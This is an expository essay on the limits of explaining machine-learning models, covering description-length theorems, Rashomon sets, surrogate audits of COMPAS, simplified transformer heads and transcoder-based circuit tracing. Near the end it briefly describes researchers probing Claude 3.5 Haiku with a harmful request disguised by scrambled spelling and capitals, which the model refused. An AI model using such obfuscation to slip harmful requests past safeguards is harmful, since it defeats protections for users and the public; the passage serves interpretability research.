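In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses description length to measure how simple an explanation is. His central theorem is that if an explanation's description length is smaller than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, which contradicts the definition of the model's description length.

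The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It does not show how many inputs the two disagree on, or by how much. Rao also makes a much stronger claim, that for nearly all random yes-or-no functions, any description even slightly shorter than the full table of answers has an error rate of at least a quarter. This is false, because a program could store three quarters of the table and give the more common of the remaining answers everywhere else, which would make it wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. Rao's proof supports the claim only for descriptions up to about 18% as long as the table.

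Applying the theorem to a real network is difficult because no program can compute the description length of every function. If one could, a short program could use it to search all possible tables in order and print the first with a description length above a million bits. That short program would then describe the table in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a function puts an upper limit on its description length, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

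Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that takes the AI's performance into account. They consider an explanation from which someone could compute the probability of every possible output for a given input. Leaving out smaller terms,

(length of the explanation) − log₂ q ≥ (description length of the right output, given the input),

where q is the probability that the AI gives to the right output. The explanation and a code of about −log₂ q bits together pick out the right output, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If that description takes 50,000 bits and the AI's loss, −log₂ q, is 10,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation for this one input takes about 40,000.

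This inequality matters mainly for AI systems with long outputs, such as language models and image generators. For a classifier with ten classes, the right label takes only a few bits to describe, so the inequality barely constrains an explanation for a single input. It is also a weak constraint if outputs are hard to describe only because they are random, since even the best possible AI would then have a high loss. Suzuki and Wang concede that the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to compute, so they can only hypothesise that language or image generation is complex enough for their conclusion to hold. The hypothesis is plausible because people tried for many years to do these tasks with short programs and failed.

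### Large networks with short descriptions

Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true only if "the model itself" means the shortest program for its function, because the network may be far larger than that program. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits. The table of labels gives the same answers on the training pictures and is over 300 times smaller.

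The network also gives answers for pictures that the table doesn't cover. But someone with the training pictures can recreate the whole network from the table, the training program and the seed for the random starting weights. If the computer repeats the arithmetic exactly, the recreated network matches the original on every input. The training program is short, so this description is still far smaller than the stored weights.

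Networks trained on true labels can have even shorter descriptions. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender who transmits the CIFAR-10 labels to a receiver who already has the pictures:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels at the full cost of 3.32 bits each.
2. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next batch using the network's predictions. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one that the network predicts with 90% confidence costs only 0.15 bits.
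4. Both retrain the network with the new labels and continue.

The total came to 45,300 bits, about 27% of what the uncompressed labels would take. This covers the network as well as the labels, because the receiver can train the same final network, which was 93.3% accurate on the test pictures. Storing the weights of a network with similar accuracy at 32 bits each would take over 428 million bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a way to estimate the final network's share of such a total, by subtracting the bits the labels would have needed if that network had predicted them all from the start. Random labels can't be compressed like this. When Blier and Ollivier tried to compress random labels for MNIST, using a different code, the total settled at the number of bits the uncompressed labels would take.

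None of these short descriptions would help a reader much. A recipe for retraining a network can reproduce all its answers without explaining why it called a particular picture a frog. Suzuki and Wang therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation. A long text can also be easy to understand if it is regular enough, such as "01" written a million times. But they argue that a short program can print any text that regular, so a function with no short description has no long, regular one either.

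### Must a perfect explanation equal the original?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", but did not prove it as a theorem. If an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A user who can't tell which ones are wrong has no good reason to trust either the explanations or the original model.

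However, two models can compute the same function in very different forms. A born-again tree matches its ensemble exactly, and a one-line rule matches a shallow sawtooth network with more than a thousand units. An unreadable model can therefore have a readable and perfectly faithful copy. Rudin says the original would then count as interpretable, but this seems doubtful when nobody could read the original without first finding the copy. Her practical point still holds, because anyone who had such a copy could use it instead of the original. She goes further and recommends training simple models directly on the data.

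Models designed to be interpretable need checking too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that many such designs later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. For example, researchers have criticised explanations based on attention, the weights that a transformer gives to different parts of its input.

An explanation can also be simpler than the model and exactly right if it covers only part of the input space. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) studies models built from logical rules, where the owners want to keep the models secret. Its method explains each decision with a rule that holds throughout a region around the input, while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model. In a decision tree, the tests on one path would be such an explanation. A ReLU network has similar regions, since it computes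 a weighted sum wherever the same units are on, but the sum may have thousands of terms and the region may be tiny.

### Errors on inputs that occur

Rudin also warns that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

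This mistake is possible only because the surrogate was fitted to real records, in which these features are correlated. A surrogate that matched COMPAS on every possible input could not make this mistake, because if changing only a person's recorded race never changed COMPAS's output, it would never change the surrogate's output either.

Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, from the expected error, the average disagreement over the inputs that actually occur. His central theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation errs on some input, which may never occur. For example, a classifier could follow a simple rule on every real photograph but also have memorised random labels for 50,000 pictures of pure noise. Its description length is almost certainly at least about 166,000 bits, yet if only photographs occur as inputs, the simple rule alone matches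 it perfectly and has no expected error. This classifier is a counterexample to Rao's lemma that a simpler explanation must also have some expected error.

A surrogate's expected error can be small when the model follows a simple rule with rare exceptions. If 1% of the inputs that occur are exceptions, a surrogate that follows the rule and ignores them all still agrees with the model 99% of the time, however long a list of them would be. The random CIFAR-10 labels follow no rule, so every training picture is in effect an exception.

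Rao describes another favourable case, in which the inputs occupy a low-dimensional part of the input space and the model's output changes gradually. The surrogate divides that part into small boxes and stores one output for each. With ten boxes along each direction, a two-dimensional sheet needs about 100 boxes, even in a space with hundreds of dimensions, whereas filling a 784-dimensional cube would take 10⁷⁸⁴.

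This makes the surrogate vastly smaller, but it may still be unreadable. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. Ten boxes along each of those 10 directions would still mean storing ten billion outputs. A steeper function needs smaller boxes, and a network that has memorised random labels may be very steep, because it has to give similar pictures different labels.

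The expected error also stays small only while the kinds of inputs stay the same. If users began to submit the noise pictures, the simple rule would disagree with the classifier on about nine in ten of them.

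## Lending and criminal-justice records: a different simple model that does as well

A network trained on records about people can often be replaced by a simple model, unlike a network that has memorised random labels, which has no short description. In a table of such records, each column is a feature that means something by itself, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most learning algorithms predict about equally well from tables like this, and that neural networks generally have no advantage. Neural networks do have an advantage on images, sound and text.

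One very simple model, a scoring system for police stops in New York, estimates the risk that a person has a weapon. It gives three points if the officer saw a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained models of increasing complexity on four sets of records, including those police stops. An additive model fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

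| Records | Outcome | Linear | Additive | Additive, with pairs of features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County defendants | reoffending | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Lending Club loans | default | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chicago arrests | involvement in a shooting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| New York police stops | weapon | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forest did best only on the police stops, where its lead was within the margin of error. None of these models was a neural network, but *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) includes some. On credit records released by FICO, the credit-scoring company, a network with two hidden layers of 512 units had an AUC of 0.794, and its additive student had 0.795.

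Such results don't necessarily help anyone understand a network, because a simple model can be as accurate as the network without being faithful to it. A simple model that is faithful may also be less accurate.

### Many good models for the same data

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an account of why accurate simple models exist. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. The Rashomon set of a class of models F contains every model that does nearly as well on the training data as the best one:

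{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

L is the training loss, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the margin. If f* misclassifies 30% of the records and θ is 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 35%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

The more good models there are, the likelier it seems that one of them is simple. Semenova and colleagues make this precise in two ways. One is to treat the simple models as a random sample from the complex class. If the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough to include a good one with over 99% probability. If 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. (Another set of examples in the paper contains a mistake. It says that 1,000 simple models are enough at a ratio of about 0.000005%, but the paper's own formula requires about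 0.5%.)

Simple models are not really a random sample, so the other theorem relies on two conditions about how models resemble each other:

1. Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much their outputs differ on average.
2. The loss changes smoothly. Two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.

If a thousand non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, the set contains at least a thousand simple models, because each ball contains a different one.

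However, the existence of one simple model does not depend on the size of the set. By the two conditions, the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is no larger than θ, that neighbour is in the set, however few other models are. A large set only means more simple models to choose from. The first condition is also very strong, because it assumes that for any network in the set, some simple model gives nearly the same outputs. That model would be a faithful surrogate, so the theorem cannot be evidence that one exists.

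### Thirty-eight datasets and a practical test

Semenova and colleagues tested their account on 38 classification datasets from a public repository, each with 3 to 784 features. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees (which add up many small trees) and support vector machines, but no neural networks. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth 7 for each split of the data, with θ at 5 points.

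On datasets where the ratio was large, all five kinds of model had training accuracies within about 5 points of each other, and they did about as well on new data as on the training data. Where the ratio was small, sometimes all five did well and sometimes their accuracies differed widely.

Even the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. This is probably largely because a full tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign two classes to them. At such ratios, the random-sampling argument would require more than 10³⁹ simple models, so it cannot explain these results. The correlation is interesting, but the theorems do not yet explain it.

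The paper also suggests running several standard algorithms before searching for a simple model, since this takes little compute, whereas finding the best small tree or rule list can be NP-hard. If very different kinds of model perform about equally well, and also do well on new data, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is worth the effort. Counting the records on which the models disagree shows whether they really are different. If their accuracies differ widely, the problem probably needs a more complex or specialised model, such as a convolutional network for images.

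This advice is sensible, although similar accuracies do not prove that the ratio is large, since they also occurred at small ratios. That may not matter in practice, because logistic regression and single trees are already fairly simple. If they match the forests, the analyst has a simple model whatever the ratio is. A margin of 5 points is also rather generous, since a lender would notice if its error rate rose from 20% to 25%.

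Semenova and colleagues think that simple models suffice for credit scoring, predicting reoffending and some medical problems. They cite a competition on the FICO records that produced fully interpretable models about as accurate as neural networks.

### From noisy labels to simpler models

Why should records about people be so favourable to simple models? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that it is because the outcomes are partly random. Whether someone reoffends within two years may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. The argument has four steps:

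1. Noise makes a model's losses more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of records, and chance then flips a fifth of the labels. The model is now wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of them. The variance of its loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19.
2. More variable losses make training accuracy a worse guide to accuracy on new records. In the paper's bound, the main term grows with the square root of the variance, so here it would rise by almost half.
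3. Analysts notice this gap when they test their models on held-out records, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, so an even simpler model may do as well.

To check the third step, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets. The gap between training and validation accuracy grew, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. To check the fourth, they measured the ratio on 19 datasets, using trees of depth 1 to 7 or linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex.

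They also prove the fourth step for trees, assuming that in every leaf of every good tree, the correctly classified records outnumber the misclassified ones by at least a share θ of the whole dataset. They say this usually holds in practice, but it limits the size of the trees the proof covers. If θ is 5%, a tree can have at most 20 leaves, so a full tree can be at most four levels deep.

The third step seems most important to me, because cross-validation selects a shallower tree only if that tree predicts held-out records at least as well as the deeper ones.

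The higher ratio is less informative than it appears, because it comes from shallow trees being a small class with far fewer bad models, not from the class having more good ones.

Noise also has an effect within a single class of models. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth 4 rose with the noise, on average. The good trees' predictions also tended to differ on more records, though not on the FICO data, which were probably already noisy. The paper gives an upper limit on this average disagreement. If θ is 1 point, the limit is about 13% of records when the best model has an error rate of 5%, and about 45% when it has an error rate of 30%. Noise can therefore allow a simple model to be as accurate as a network while the two give different answers.

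### Accurate without being faithful, and the reverse

Two models that are each 70% accurate on yes-or-no cases may agree on as few as 40% of them, the same bound that applies to any student and teacher. They could therefore give opposite answers for 60 out of 100 loan applicants. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of cases.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked at the opposite case, in which a surrogate is close to the network but loses what made the network useful. He fitted a linear surrogate g to the outputs of a network f that predicts a number, and measured the fit with a linearity score:

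λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

The score is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the network's average output. The same measure is called R² when the target is the true value rather than the network's output.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the wavy function x·sin(x) with some noise. The network had an R² of 0.98, while its linearity score was about zero, as one would expect. He then used records of medical insurance costs:

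| Model | R² on the true costs |
|---|---|
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network itself explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the ordinary linear model did. A surrogate can easily lose a gain of that size and still have a high linearity score.

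More surprisingly, the surrogate did worse than the linear model trained on the data. Both models are linear, so linearity can't explain the gap. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of person, the best linear fit to its predictions would also have been the best linear fit to the costs, and the two models would have tied. The gap must therefore come from errors in the network that a linear model could partly have corrected, or from chance differences between samples.

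Eshbaugh's third dataset was California house prices. He trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. Results here are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), so lower is better.

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
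| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network's predictions about equally well in mid-priced and expensive districts, but it predicted actual prices much worse than the network in mid-priced districts and better in expensive ones. The network had evidently learned something that did not carry over to expensive districts, and the surrogate had left some of it out. Someone who judged the network by the surrogate would have missed the problem.

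### What an additive student can show

An additive student is more flexible than a linear one but still easy to read. It has the form

F(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ),

where each h is a curve for one feature. In the 2018 experiments, Tan and colleagues fitted the curves to a network's outputs (logits, for classifiers) under squared error, using either small trees or smooth splines. A reader can plot each curve and see how the prediction changes over the whole range of that feature. These are the results for the spline students:

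| Records | Measure of accuracy | Network | Student | RMSE between student and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.14 |
| Pneumonia patients | AUC | 0.822 | 0.821 | 0.35 |
| Magic (telescope data) | AUC | 0.941 | 0.906 | 1.75 |
| Lending Club risk scores | RMSE | 1.91 | 2.34 | 1.71 |
| Bicycle rentals | RMSE | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

On the FICO records, the student was accurate and close to the network. A difference of 0.14 in the logit changes a probability of 50% by about 3.5 percentage points. There was no control student from another network, so some of this closeness may reflect general competence. On the telescope data and bicycle rentals, the student was less accurate than the network and not close to it.

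The curves can reveal what a network has learned. Tan and colleagues added 1 to the bicycle rentals whenever the humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network, and found a bump of the right size in the student's humidity curve. On the FICO records, experts expected the prediction to move in a particular direction as each of 16 features increased, and the curves matched their expectations for 15. The exception was the number of months since a person's most recent credit account was opened, where experts expected the curve to fall but it rose. When Tan and colleagues varied this feature in the network's own inputs, the prediction rose for 70% of the records. The student's curve therefore reflected the network's actual behavior, although a single curve does not describe every record.

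An additive student cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In a test with artificial data, Tan and colleagues added the product x₁x₂ to a function, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The student's curve for x₂ did not change, because for any value of x₂ the product averages zero over x₁.

The extreme case is exclusive-or, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose both bits are fair and independent. Any additive function F of two bits satisfies

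F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0),

because both sides contain the same four curve values. For exclusive-or, the left side should be 0 and the right side 2. The best compromise under squared error makes both sums equal to 1 and divides each evenly, so F is ½ on all four inputs. Both curves are flat. A reader would conclude that neither bit matters, although together they determine the answer completely.

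A decision tree with three tests computes exclusive-or exactly, so the function's complexity doesn't cause this failure. Adding a term for the pair of features would also fix the failure. But the 24 FICO features form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, so a student with a term for every possible interaction would be unreadable.

### Replacing a black box or auditing it

Rudin and colleagues recommend training an interpretable model directly on the data instead of explaining a black box. They argue there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that people catch more of the errors in data and models they can understand. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in these have affected its scores, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree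 that uses a couple of variables.

This is a strong case against adopting a program like COMPAS. Anyone choosing a model for loans or bail should at least try simple ones first, and these do not need to be faithful copies of a more complex model. One simple form lost a lot of accuracy on the bicycle-rental data, which is a reason to try other simple forms before settling for a network.

The advice is less helpful when someone else has already deployed the black box. A small tree that predicts reoffending cannot explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score, or whether it treated some groups worse than others. An auditor needs a surrogate of COMPAS itself, even if a better model is available.

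In their 2017 audits, Tan and colleagues trained two additive models on the same records, one to imitate the black box's scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Differences between the two models' curves show where the scores depart from what the outcomes justify. The method worked well where the answer was known, recovering the three, one and one points of the police-stop scoring system and giving flat curves to the eight features that the Chicago police said their score did not use.

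The additive student did much worse on COMPAS, with an RMSE of 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 10. Always guessing the average would give 2.9 if the scores were spread evenly over the scale. A random forest, which has far more capacity, did no better, at 2.02. With pairs of features included, adding 3,000 records reduced the additive student's error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The main problem therefore seems to be neither limited capacity nor a shortage of records.

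Tan and colleagues suspected that the public records lacked some features that COMPAS uses. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two additive models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was about 0.1 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. So a simple model can predict reoffending from these records about as well as a complex one can, but no student model, however large, could copy COMPAS from them.

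The missing features also make the audit's findings harder to interpret. The student model of COMPAS gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes justified. COMPAS could be biased, or race could be standing in for something missing from the records. Rudin raised the same difficulty about ProPublica's analysis. An auditor who could run COMPAS on inputs of their choice could much more easily tell which, by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the score changed.

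## Transformers: simplified stand-ins that fail on new kinds of input

The auditors of COMPAS had neither the program nor all of its inputs. Researchers who study a transformer often have all of its weights, so they can simplify the network itself, one part at a time, and run the simplified version. Several of these stand-ins have matched the original networks closely on some inputs and poorly on others.

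A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has two parts. One is a dense network with one hidden layer, often called an MLP, which works on each token separately. The other is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A language model uses the final residual stream to assign a probability to every possible next token.

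### Balanced brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [ ]" the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each transformer had two layers, each with one attention head, and represented each token with 32 numbers. The researchers scored the transformers on closing brackets that came at least ten places after the brackets they closed.

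An earlier paper had described how a two-layer transformer could do this task:

1. The first head counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages them over the string so far. After "( [ ]" the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the three positions gives a depth of 1.
2. The second head finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth, here "(", and the network outputs its partner.

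The trained transformers seemed to work in a similar way. They were perfect on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with brackets of other types, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head in three ways. They left the rest of the network alone, so each simplified version could still run on any string.

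- **Projection:** They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found the directions in which these varied most. The simplified head used only the first few of these directions.
- **Clustering:** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the average of its group. A reader can then describe the head by listing which groups attend to which.
- **One-hot attention:** They gave all the weight to the token with the highest score, so weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 became 1, 0 and 0. This method needs no training data.

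With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected version made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, their predictions differed considerably, although the original still got nearly everything right. Clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who judged the transformer by these stand-ins would have underestimated how well it had learned the general rule.

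The simplified heads tended to attend to a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. This suggests that simplification preserved whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which the keys and queries strongly encode, but lost some of the finer detail. On deeply nested strings, a version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

However, the strings with familiar patterns were unusually easy. None had more than 30 tokens, while most training strings were much longer. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, almost all had new patterns, because even 15 pairs of brackets can form about 9.7 million patterns. The results on these strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The projected version therefore already diverged from the original model on ordinary data, but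 testing on short, familiar strings hid the problem. The deeper strings are a better test of what happens on a new kind of input.

One-hot attention, in contrast, was faithful to the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest weight but still answered wrongly because it gave too much weight to other brackets. One-hot attention avoided this error by using only the bracket with the highest weight. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

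### Why the simplified heads diverge

Finding the best projection is a solved mathematical problem, so the projected head did not fail by getting stuck during training, as identical students did. Friedman and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The first is that the 1,000 strings used for fitting contained no deep nesting. If the transformer uses additional directions to represent greater depths, the projection drops them. In that case, including deeper strings in the fitting data might help.

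A direction can also matter a great deal even if the keys and queries vary little along it. Suppose one direction accounts for 95% of the variation and another for 1%. If the second decides between two brackets with nearly equal scores, a simplified head that keeps only the first will often choose the wrong bracket, even though it captures most of the variation. More data would not necessarily fix this.

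The transformers also had little spare capacity. Friedman and colleagues had tried sizes from 2 to 64 numbers per token, and 32 was the smallest that reliably gave over 99% accuracy on fresh strings. So it is not very surprising that a head restricted to four dimensions lost something important.

### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens on a more practical task by training larger transformers to predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models, which had four layers with four attention heads each, on about 202,000 Java functions. They then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and compared predictions on characters that the original model got right.

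Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the transformers had never seen, than on new Java functions. But it was no lower on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code often reveal which bracket comes next, so a less precise head does little harm.

The effect of simplification also depended on what the transformer had to predict. Agreement fell most between Java and the other languages on closing brackets and on names that had appeared earlier in the function, and less on spaces and Java's reserved words. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

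That head appears to be an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a function has already used the name "total" and the text now reads "tot", an induction head can find the earlier "tot" and predict "a". To do this, it has to pick out one exact place. Friedman and colleagues conclude that simplification does the most damage on tasks like this, which they call "algorithmic", where the network must use a particular feature precisely. Losing one clue matters less when predicting a space, because many nearby characters can help.

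This explanation fits the results, but the pattern does not hold for every task. On a task that translates commands such as "turn thrice" into a series of actions, simplification caused no extra disagreement when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a little when the commands or actions were longer than in training. All of these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one head at a time. They expect that simplifying a group of connected parts could cause larger differences.

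### Transcoders in large language models

Researchers now often replace the dense layers of large language models, whose hidden units are hard to interpret because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to reproduce a dense layer's output from the same input, using only a few of its units at a time. Researchers call the units features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might make the model more likely to name a sport.

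Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the output of its own dense layer and all later ones. Write xˡ for the residual stream at layer l. The features there have the activations

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ),

where Eˡ is a matrix of weights and JumpReLU outputs its input if this exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The reconstructed output of dense layer l is then

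ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + … + Dˡˡaˡ,

where each matrix D carries the features of one layer to the output of another. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷˡ and the dense layer's real output, added up over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. This is a form of distillation in which the dense layers are the teachers and the original model's internal states are the transfer set.

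Ameisen and colleagues trained one transcoder for an 18-layer research model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest versions had these properties:

| Original model | Features | Average number active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The replacement model substitutes the features for all the dense layers and keeps the original attention layers. It is large, with millions of features, and is simpler only because a reader can ignore the features that are inactive on any one token and people can often describe the active ones.

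### How often the replacement agrees

In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire calls this a full replacement model because it runs without the original dense layers. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

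The reconstruction error of 11.5% makes the replacement look more accurate than it is. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes the accuracy of each layer's reconstruction from that of the whole replacement model. The two can differ because errors accumulate. During training, every feature receives the original model's internal states, but in the full replacement, later features receive states that earlier ones have distorted, a kind of input they were not trained on. One remedy, which the paper uses, is to train the replacement to match the original's final probabilities as well as its layer outputs.

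Some newer figures are much higher than 50%, but they come from very different tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The prompts came from the paper's own study of how AI agents store and retrieve memories, with 50 for each stage of the process. The result is good evidence about those prompts but little evidence about general text.

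A high percentage can also reflect how easy most tokens are. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse features that account for the differences between a base language model and a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The base model agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens without these features and on 86.4% to 90.8% with them. The 60.8% baseline serves the same purpose as a control student, and Ameisen and colleagues' exclusion of easy tokens partly does too.

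Image models also lose accuracy when transcoders replace all their dense layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports, for example, that accuracy fell from 61.65% to 51.12% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.34% to 70.78% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. By the bound on agreement, the replacement and the original must have disagreed on at least 10.5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and 13.6% of the ImageNet ones. Replacing only the last few layers did almost no harm, as one would expect if errors build up from layer to layer.

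An image generator's simplified replacement can match the original's output to varying degrees. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 dense layers of the generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders. The resulting pictures generally keep the original's composition, objects and style, but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The replacement may therefore be good enough for studying why a dog appears on the left of the picture, but it would not help explain the texture of the dog's fur.

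### Error terms and an exact match

To explain one particular output, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model on one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every dense layer at every token.
2. Subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from each output. If a dense layer outputs 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.4, the error term is 0.6.
3. Add these error terms to the replacement model as constants.
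4. Fix the attention weights, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its internal states, at the values they had in the original.

This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would produce this match however poor the transcoder was, so it is not evidence of fidelity. An error term that is 0.6 on that prompt might need to be −1.2 on another, so researchers have to build a new local model for each prompt.

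Fixing the attention weights makes the local model much easier to analyse, because the input to each feature becomes a weighted sum of earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph and trace an answer back through it. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital" and "Analytics" activating others that promote an acronym with D or A in the right place, and these promote "DAG". Even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

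The graphs are least helpful where the error terms are large. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for a password-stealing program, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. Researchers studying how a model could be misused would want explanations of this kind of input.

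Fixing the attention weights also removes part of the explanation. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option as correct, because that information had affected the answer through attention.

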